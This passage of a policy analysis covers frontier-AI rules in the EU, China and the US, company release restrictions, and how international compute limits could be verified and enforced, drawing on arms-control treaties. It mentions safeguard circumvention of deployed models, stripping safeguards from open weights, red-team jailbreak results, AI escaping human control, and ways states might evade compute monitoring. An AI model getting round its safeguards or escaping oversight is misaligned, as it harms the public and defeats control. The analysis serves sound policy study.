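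Developers of general-purpose models face duties instead of bans. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model has taken or will take 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer may argue that the model is not among the most advanced and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires the developer to test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Open-weight models above the threshold are not exempt. The developer does not need permission to release the model, even though the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* lists nuclear, chemical and biological attacks and escape from human control among the risks.

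The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to examine a model through an online connection or its source code, and its *Article 93* allows it to request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe €600 million.

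The European Commission has begun enforcing the EU AI Act by asking companies for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives 1 September and reports that more than 30 companies received them. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for each company questioned. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The complaint is reasonable,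 since a regulator this small will have to choose which declarations to check.

For controlling weapons, the act's exclusions matter more than its fines. The act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that builds a system only for an army need not comply, but it must if it also sells the system to hospitals. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* adds that national security, which the act excludes, is hard to distinguish from public security, which it covers.

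The act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. The Commission narrows this gap by treating a model as marketed if a company uses it internally for work essential to a product it sells. A company that used an unreleased model only to design the next model could still argue that the act did not apply. This use may be the most dangerous if the model escapes or greatly speeds up AI research.

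The rules also leave a gap for modified models. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing safeguards usually takes far less. If an open model was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a person who removed its safeguards would take on those duties only if they used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

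### Chinese rules

China comes closest to requiring approval. Its 2023 interim measures apply to generative AI services offered to the public on the mainland. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. Regulators run their own tests on models, so in practice registration works like a licence.

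The accompanying technical standard names 31 risks, including threats to state power and "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of personal rights. Companies test their models with at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. A model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it should not answer. These tests are designed mainly to control what a chatbot tells the public. They can catch some dangerous advice, but they do not measure whether a model can break into a network.

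The measures exempt companies and laboratories that develop AI without offering it to the mainland Chinese public. They regulate services, so they do not clearly cover a company that only publishes model weights. A 2025 government framework discusses loss of control and AI help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it is not binding. Chinese officials are used to stopping launches, so China could add tests for catastrophic abilities faster than a country that would first have to build a licensing system.

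### State laws and bills in the United States

California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026. Companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a report on each new model when they release it. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The state cannot block a release. In 2024 the governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have banned releases posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

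New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the ban's removal before signing the act.

No federal law requires a company to test a model or get approval before releasing it. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary national security assessments and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. The same month, the government required export licences for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safeguards. The government can thus restrict a model quickly, but it does so through export law, which does not protect people from misuse by domestic customers.

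The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Anthropic circulated a competing draft, which Politico published in October. The table relies on summaries by BillTrack50 and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) for the FRONTIER Act, and on *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) for Anthropic's draft.

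| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who checks the companies? | Annual independent auditors; licensed verifiers for the largest companies | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department but need no licence |
| Who can stop a model? | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | A federal court, if the department petitions it |
| When? | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |
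| What happens to state laws? | Overrides their frontier AI rules; keeps consumer and child protection | Does the same, and also stops states suspending models over catastrophic risk |

According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, the bill defines the danger as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) gives the same figures for the draft.

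Hashim argues that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim credits the draft with better rules on security, escaped models and automated AI research. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Anthropic responded to the criticism by saying that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would revise it.

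A court offers a company protection against an official who wants to punish it for political reasons. But a court case takes weeks, and thousands of people can download a model's weights in a day. Congress could let the commerce secretary suspend a release for two weeks and require a judge's approval to extend the suspension.

Supporters and critics also disagree about fixed standards. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers to technical rules in the statute because good practice changes quickly. His argument is sound as long as officials can withdraw a lenient verifier's licence. Anthropic's draft also avoids fixed technical rules, but it would never let the department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

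According to Mills, two Democratic senators, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, want a permanent AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department and fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A year-long violation could cost $91 million. All these bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first. Democrats have won both chambers of the next Congress, so the sponsors may introduce stronger versions then.

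### The consumer protection probe and the November lawsuit

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating AI companies under an existing law. CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026) reported that the agency confirmed the subpoenas in mid-October, as part of an investigation that began that summer. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*) reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies.

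The FTC can act against deceptive and unfair practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The unfairness test could cover a dangerous product even if its maker never lied about it, but the FTC would have to show that the injury falls on consumers. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence, but it can impose an order that lasts for years and seek fines if the company breaks it. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

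On 12 November, non-profit groups including Public Citizen filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to Claims Journal, the groups want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders, who have warned that the technology could threaten humanity.

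The groups must first show that the companies' conduct cost them money or property. A 2023 ruling by California's Supreme Court helps them, because it held that an organisation can meet this condition by diverting staff time to fight a practice that threatens its mission. The remedy is a bigger obstacle. State judges sometimes decline such cases when a decision would mean setting complex economic policy, as stopping a whole industry's research clearly would. A narrower order, such as one requiring outside tests before a release, would be easier for a judge to write and supervise. Even if the groups lose, the companies may have to hand over internal documents about risks.

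### What companies restrict themselves

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or defend widely used software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, its models refuse fewer requests from security workers who verify their identity.

Such programmes are the AI industry's nearest equivalent to DNA order screening. They let defenders use a model that would be dangerous to release publicly, and the company can cancel an account if someone misuses it. They also leave a private company to decide who gets protected first. A large bank is more likely to be on the list than a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains software that both institutions depend on. Open-weight models have recently been four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, so a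 restricted release gives defenders a head start of only months.

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot vet its customers, so it has to change the model itself. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, according to The Next Web's article *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still above its predecessor's 33 per cent.

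The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. The new model still gained 48 points over its predecessor, compared with the 57.5 it would have gained without the removal, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement in hacking. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and by 3 December the model led all open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The removal evidently left the model generally useful, which should make other companies more willing to copy Moonshot.

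Removing dangerous text from a model's training data probably works better against biological weapons than against hacking. A model cannot easily work out facts about a virus it has never read about, but a model that programs well already has most of the skills an attacker needs. O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data of small language models. The models resisted relearning this material when trained on 300 million tokens of it, but they could still use dangerous information that a user included in a question. An AI agent that can search the internet could find that information itself.

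### One hazardous model under three legal systems

Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Tests show that the model can break into most small companies' networks, although its safeguards block most requests to do so. The company plans to offer online access in March 2027 and to publish the weights in June.

| Stage | European Union | China | United States |
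| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Notify the Commission | No registration yet | Publish a safety framework; report risks from internal use to California |
| Online access | Test the model and reduce the risks; no approval | Security assessment and registration before a public launch | Publish a report on the model; no approval |
| Publishing weights | The same duties | Not clearly covered | The same report |
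| After an attack | Report serious incidents; possible withdrawal and fine | Authorities can order changes or suspend the service | Report critical incidents to California and New York |

Only China requires government approval before the launch, and it tests mainly for other dangers. In Europe, the Commission could ask the company in April to withdraw the model, and the company could shut down access that day. In July, the same request would stop only downloads from the company itself.

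Suppose criminals download the weights, remove the safeguards and use the model to disable a group of hospitals, causing two deaths and $300 million in damage. The deaths would probably make this a serious incident under the European act. California might not require a report, because its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It also covers cyberattacks only where a model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here criminals were directing it.

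Small changes in the facts would change which laws apply. If the company had used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the European duties would still apply but the Californian ones would not. If it had built the system exclusively for a defence ministry, the European act would not apply. If it offered the model only to customers abroad, China's rules for public services would not cover it.

### Capture, moves abroad and irreversible release

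Large companies can exploit these rules. Under Anthropic's draft, developers may pay their own evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Before 2008, banks similarly paid credit rating agencies to rate mortgage bonds and could switch to another agency, and the agencies gave top ratings to bonds that later collapsed. A regulator could avoid this by collecting a fee from each developer and assigning the evaluator itself. It should also publish how many models the evaluators fail, because evaluators that pass every model for years have probably been captured by the developers.

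High fixed costs also help incumbents, which is a good reason to exempt small developers of harmless models. But a small company can publish a dangerous model as easily as a large one, so an exemption based on revenue alone, like the one in California's framework requirement, would be a mistake.

Companies can escape rules on research by moving abroad more easily than they can escape rules on sale. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that supplies the European market, so it would still cover one that moved its headquarters to Dubai. A company can, however, withhold its product. In 2024 Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 image-reading models excluded users in the EU, although Europeans willing to ignore the licence could still find copies. A government that loses access to a useful model will face pressure to weaken its rules, so countries with large markets would do better to adopt the same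 tests together.

Regulators have to act before a model's weights are published. Moonshot's customers had online access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before anyone could download it. A legal minimum of several months between online access and the release of weights would give outside testers time to remove the safeguards and see what the model can do without them, and give defenders time to repair the flaws the model finds. Getting open models later would be a real drawback for researchers and small companies, but most could use the online version in the meantime. The delay should apply only to models that add substantially to what existing open models can do, because delaying other models would not make anyone safer.

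## Checking compliance, answering violations and ending restrictions

A government can send inspectors into a company at home, but it needs permission to send them into another country. Limits between states therefore depend on verification, which means gathering enough evidence to justify one party's confidence that another is complying. The nuclear, chemical and biological treaties differ greatly in how they verify compliance, and a serious violation has tested each of them.

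### Three approaches to inspection

States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, the IAEA's checks that nobody diverts civilian material to bombs. They work like an audit:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the designs of the plants that handle it.
2. Each plant records what enters, what leaves and what remains.
3. Inspectors count, weigh and sample the material, and fit seals and cameras to detect any movement between visits.
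4. The agency takes the opening stock, adds receipts, subtracts shipments and compares the result with what is there.
5. If the state cannot explain a gap, the agency can demand a special inspection, and its board can report the state to the UN Security Council.

The IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in use, according to an agency statement quoted by Scher and colleagues. The agency aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, within a month if the plutonium is already separated from spent fuel. Detecting a loss is much harder in a plant that dissolves fuel than in a store of sealed rods. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the error can be as much as 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs.

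Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention also start by declaring their weapons, the factories that made them and the civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. OPCW inspectors watch the weapons being destroyed and visit some of the civilian plants each year.

The convention provides challenge inspections for undeclared places. Any member may request one at any site in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state can keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they enter the country, and may cover equipment unrelated to the accusation.

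No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. A government that asks for one may reveal what its spies know, and if the inspectors find nothing, it looks foolish and invites a request in return. The United States has repeatedly accused Russia of keeping a chemical weapons programme but has never requested a challenge inspection there.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Members are supposed to report each year on their high-security laboratories and vaccine plants, but only about half do, and nobody checks the reports. Negotiators worked for six years on an inspection protocol until the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. Inspectors could indeed miss cheats, because a fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow a weapon, and its owner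 can sterilise it before an inspection. A member can also complain to the Security Council. Russia did so in 2022 about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, but the Council rejected its proposal for an investigation.

### Violations that inspectors missed

| Case | What the checks missed | How it came out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq, nuclear, before 1991 | Secret uranium enrichment, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly | Defeat in the Gulf War, then inspections with much wider powers |
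| Soviet Union, biological, 1970s to 1992 | The whole programme | Defectors, then an admission by Boris Yeltsin |
| North Korea, nuclear, 1992 | Earlier plutonium production | IAEA samples and American satellite pictures |
| Syria, nuclear, 2007 | An undeclared reactor | Foreign intelligence and an Israeli air raid |
| Syria, chemical, from 2013 | Part of the arsenal | Samples, further gas attacks and the government's fall |

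The IAEA missed part of Iraq's nuclear programme because in practice it checked only what states declared. Its inspectors went to the Tuwaitha nuclear centre about twice a year, counted the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared and found it all there. Elsewhere in the complex, Iraqi scientists were developing calutrons, machines that use large magnets to separate uranium. In June 1991 a team with new powers from the Security Council photographed lorries carrying calutron parts away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places and test surfaces for traces of uranium. More than 140 states have accepted it, but it is voluntary.

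UN inspectors uncovered Iraq's biological programme partly through trade records. They found that the country had imported tens of tonnes of material for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made biological weapons, and disclosed much more after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the following month.

Nobody had comparable powers in the Soviet Union. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued for years about whether to believe them. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run an institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain and described the programme. The convention had been in force for 17 years when Yeltsin acknowledged the violation. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke,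 2026) cites his statement as an instance of a member admitting that it had broken the convention.

Inspectors in North Korea found evidence of a violation, but the governments backing them failed to stop the country from building a bomb. North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but IAEA samples indicated that it had done so several times. The agency demanded a special inspection, and in March 1993 North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that notice a day before it took effect and later froze its plutonium plants under a deal with the United States. After the deal collapsed, North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after the first warning.

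Syria had already accepted nuclear safeguards when it secretly built its reactor. Israel bombed the building in September 2007, but the IAEA did not conclude until 2011 that it had very likely been a reactor. The government also kept amending its incomplete declaration of chemical weapons as inspectors found traces of undeclared substances. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, after investigators blamed its air force for attacks with sarin and chlorine. Even then, no member requested a challenge inspection. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might need checking, several times the number Assad had declared.

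### How soon would anyone notice?

Suppose that spies and inspectors together have a 20 per cent chance of discovering a secret programme in any one year, independently of other years. Over five years the chance is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

A 67 per cent chance might be enough for nuclear weapons, because a bomb programme usually takes many years. Iraq had worked on enrichment for most of a decade by 1991 and still had no bomb. A banned AI training run can be much shorter. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, one would take about four months on 100 hidden H100 chips and 12 days on 1,000.

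| Time | Chance of discovery at 20 per cent a year |
| --- | --- |
| 12 days | 0.7 per cent |
| 4 months | 7 per cent |
| 1 year | 20 per cent |
| 5 years | 67 per cent |
| 10 years | 89 per cent |

Inspectors would need a yearly detection rate of about 96 per cent to have a 67 per cent chance of catching the four-month run before it ended. In practice they would have longer, because the cheating state must first collect chips, prepare a building and recruit staff. If these preparations took two years, the chance of discovery by the end of the run would be about 40 per cent.

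Using several detection methods at once also helps. Six independent methods, each with a 20 per cent chance of detecting a violation within a year, would together have a 74 per cent chance of detecting it within a year and a 36 per cent chance within four months. But the methods are unlikely to be fully independent, since a government that can hide a building from satellites can probably also choose staff who will keep quiet.

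More sensitive checks raise more false alarms. If one of 1,000 data centres were cheating, and a yearly check caught 20 per cent of cheats but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest sites, it would flag about ten honest sites in an average year, and only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be right. An alarm that unreliable could justify sending inspectors, but it would fall far short of justifying a bombing.

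### Following chips and checking what they do

Inspections are more likely to succeed if inspectors track each chip continuously. Under Article VI of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, monitors would follow each new AI chip from the factory, through testing and assembly, to a declared data centre. They would also monitor production of the fast memory that AI chips need. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the agreement's council could cap total output to prevent countries from stockpiling chips before leaving the agreement.

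The drafters use the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a precedent. It allowed 13 years of monitoring at former missile factories, where inspectors could weigh and sometimes x-ray any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. A chip fits in a pocket, so inspectors at the gate would not be enough. They would have to work inside the chip factory and account for every chip, including those that fail testing.

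Article VII covers chips already in data centres. Its methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If the agreement's technical body could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The body could also require slow cables between chips. With 2025 methods, training moves far more data between chips than answering users does, so slow cables would make training impractical but still let the chips answer users.

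Inspectors could also rerun some of the work that an owner declares. In outline:

1. The owner records the code, data and random choices behind each job, and saves copies of the model at intervals.
2. The owner gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of these records, which makes later changes detectable.
3. Inspectors pick a few intervals at random and repeat them on a separate set of chips that both sides trust.
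4. They compare the result with the next saved copy.

If 5 per cent of the intervals were false, 60 random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. A rerun does not always exactly match even a truthful record, because chips may round numbers in a different order. Inspectors must therefore allow small differences without letting cheats exploit them.

A successful rerun confirms a declared job but does not rule out an undeclared one on the same chips. Inspectors therefore have to compare the declared work with the most computing the chips could have done. As with the IAEA's plutonium accounting, a small percentage error in a large total can hide a violation. At a realistic speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days, so a 10 per cent error in that estimate is 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to hide a run at the legal limit.

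*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification. Each could in principle check compliance on its own, so the others would still work if one failed.

| Layer | How it works | What is not ready |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in chips | Chips log their activity for confidential analysis | Designs that rival states trust; insecure chips may need replacing |
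| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices intercept data passing between chips | Suitable taps, and software to match the data to declared work |
| Sensors outside the chips | Power meters and similar devices estimate total work, and trusted chips rerun samples | Tests for code written to fool a rerun; tamper-proof enclosures |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Little, but success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
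| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Little, but success depends on how well staff lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Little, but other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

The three layers that rely on people could start soon. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. They found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but experts have not yet tried to break most of these designs. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip features that could withstand attacks by a capable state. In 2025, they knew of no significant progress since that estimate. They hope that fitting such features to existing chips would take only one to two years if governments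 already knew where the chips were.

The two proposals also leave a gap. Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of chips for several months, while the draft agreement sets its limit at 16 chips. A hidden cluster of 100 to 1,000 chips falls in between, and governments would depend mostly on informants and spies to find it.

The draft would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres, and rely more on automated checks there. No army would accept much more access, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so at such a site. Scher and colleagues also concede that inspectors can more easily detect the training of a new model than dangerous research done by an existing one.

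The draft borrows challenge inspections of suspected sites from the chemical convention and speeds them up. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But every council member would have to consent to an inspection, and the first two members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. Drafters should go back to the chemical convention's rule that a request proceeds unless a large majority stops it. In a council of two, each member could then inspect the other on demand.

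### Sanctions, interdiction, sabotage and force

A member that suspected a violation would first ask for an explanation. The accused member would have to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer it within five days, half the time the chemical convention allows. The council could then order more monitoring, require the accused to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include hacking and military strikes. These decisions would also need consensus, so neither the United States nor China would have to accept a ruling against itself.

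Sanctions are the mildest serious response and usually the slowest. Years of sanctions helped persuade Iran to accept limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, in exchange for relief. The United States left that deal in 2018, and Iran then exceeded the limits. North Korea has kept building weapons despite the sanctions the Security Council imposed in 2006. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions. Sanctions could come too late to stop an AI training run, which could finish before diplomats agreed on a first list of banned goods.

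Interdiction, the seizure of goods on their way to a violator, can work faster. In October 2003 American and European officials diverted a Libya-bound ship and seized its centrifuge parts. Libya renounced its nuclear programme two months later, after secret talks that had begun before the seizure. Officials could also intercept an advanced chipmaking machine, which weighs over 100 tonnes. They would miss many small parcels of chips, though, and could not seize a model sent over the internet.

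Sabotage slows a programme without an open attack. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly developed together, destroyed many of Iran's enrichment centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them, and the worm spread to computers in other countries. An attacker could also corrupt an AI training run, and the victim might mistake the damage for an ordinary fault. The victim would then be less likely to retaliate, but it would also have no reason to stop the violation, because it would not know it was being punished.

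Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor destroyed the building, but historians still debate whether it delayed an Iraqi bomb or pushed the work into the secret programme that inspectors later missed. Syria did not retaliate for Israel's 2007 raid. Iran's case has been far more dangerous. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. By November 2026 Washington and Tehran had settled into a "frozen war" of rival blockades, according to *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026). AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that attacks had repeatedly shut the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for Middle Eastern oil. The nuclear dispute may be only one cause of that war, but a government planning a limited strike cannot assume that the other side will respond with restraint.

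Scher and colleagues include force because they think an explicit threat deters better than a vague one. An attacker could use force only as a last resort, and would have to spare civilians where practical and publish its targets and the conditions for stopping. Other members would promise not to treat a measured strike as aggression or retaliate for it. That promise might hold if the target were a small country with few allies, but it would do little to restrain a nuclear-armed government whose largest data centre had just been bombed.

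The legal basis is also weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and most international lawyers would not count a training run as one. The Security Council unanimously condemned the Osirak raid.

The draft's biggest flaw is that it would let one member attack alone on "credible evidence", with the council reviewing the strike afterwards, but would require everyone's consent before an inspection. This would make it easier to attack a data centre than to inspect one. Inspection should be nearly automatic, and except in a genuine emergency, no member should use force until the accused has refused an inspection or inspectors have confirmed the violation.

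### States that stay outside

A treaty cannot bind a state that never joined it, so the draft relies on pressure. Members could trade AI chips with one another fairly freely, but would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to non-members. Non-members could still rent chips in monitored data centres, though the drafters suggest ending this too if necessary. Members would be encouraged to spy on non-members, and the provisions on force would also apply to those states.

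Because so few companies make advanced chips, this gives governments a strong reason to join. Exceptions would weaken that reason. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group allowed its members to sell civilian nuclear technology to India, which had tested nuclear bombs and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan has since asked for similar treatment.

Taiwan needs its own arrangement because it makes most of the world's advanced chips and China does not recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the IAEA inspects its nuclear plants under an agreement that also includes the United States.

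### Deciding when limits should end

Drafters have given much less attention to ending an agreement than to starting one. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with set criteria for voiding the whole treaty. Most deal instead with a single member that wants to leave. The table compares several treaties with the two AI proposals.

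| Agreement | Notice needed to leave | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003; many members do not recognise it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months | Nobody has left |
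| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 90 days | Nobody has left |
| Scher and colleagues' AI draft, 2025 | 12 months | Proposal |
| Finke's AI proposal, 2026 | Four months | Proposal |

Finke assumes a cap on training compute that members raise in steps, and proposes four tests for any condition that would trigger an increase. Accuracy means the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies try to meet it with minimal effort or opponents try to block it. Verifiability means everyone can tell when members have met it. The condition should also preserve sovereignty, by giving a government that changes its mind a way out, and have precedent, meaning it has worked in earlier treaties. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

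No condition passes all four. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but it is unrelated to safety. A period without AI accidents is also easy to check, but somebody who wanted to keep the limits could stage an accident, and the safe use of weak models is poor evidence about strong ones. Progress in safety research is the most accurate condition, but it is hard to measure. In one project that Finke describes, paid testers attacked a model for 3,000 hours, and none made it produce harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days.

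Finke therefore recommends that members agree on the limits now and the conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or end them. This plan reflects how little anyone knows, but a government that wanted the limits gone could simply reject every proposal and refuse an extension. The draft by Scher and colleagues instead makes the limits hard to end, because it runs indefinitely and either the United States or China could permanently block a change. As a compromise, drafters could keep the existing cap during a deadlock for a fixed period, perhaps five more years, and have an independent panel publish its judgement of each rejected proposal.

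Finke's four-month notice period is based on the fear that a country outside the agreement could get enough chips to match the agreement's members and start building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when building began would be free to respond by the time the outsider finished. About 28 per cent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods.

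That would protect members from outsiders but not from one another. A departing member would already have its data centres, and the largest of these could complete a banned run within hours of the notice expiring. Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory or destroy them during the 12-month notice period. A government angry enough to leave would be unlikely to comply. Scher and colleagues also mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. These would be more likely to work, provided both sides installed them at the beginning, but each government would have to trust the other not to use them in an unrelated crisis.

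### What followed New START

New START expired without a successor. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* lists the treaty's checks as 18 on-site inspections a year and a data exchange every six months. These checks stopped well before the treaty expired. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* explains that the two sides paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2023 Russia suspended both inspections and data exchanges over American support for Ukraine.

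American officials could still estimate Russia's forces by satellite and other remote methods. They judged that Russia was probably close to the limit on deployed warheads for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it slightly, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The paper argues that future agreements may have to rely on such methods, because neither government is likely to admit the other's inspectors soon. Satellites can count missile silos and bombers, but they would be much less useful for finding out what a data centre is computing.

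Vladimir Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to New START's numerical limits for another year. Donald Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Six days later Russia's foreign minister said that Moscow would respect the limits for as long as Washington did. In July a Russian envoy acknowledged that the United States had not announced an increase in warheads, but accused it of preparing to use its reserve, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta.

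Both sides could expand their deployed arsenals quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load hundreds of weapons onto bombers within days or weeks and add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles. If both loaded as many as they could, their deployed arsenals might nearly double. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that losing the exchange of information encourages each side to plan for the worst.

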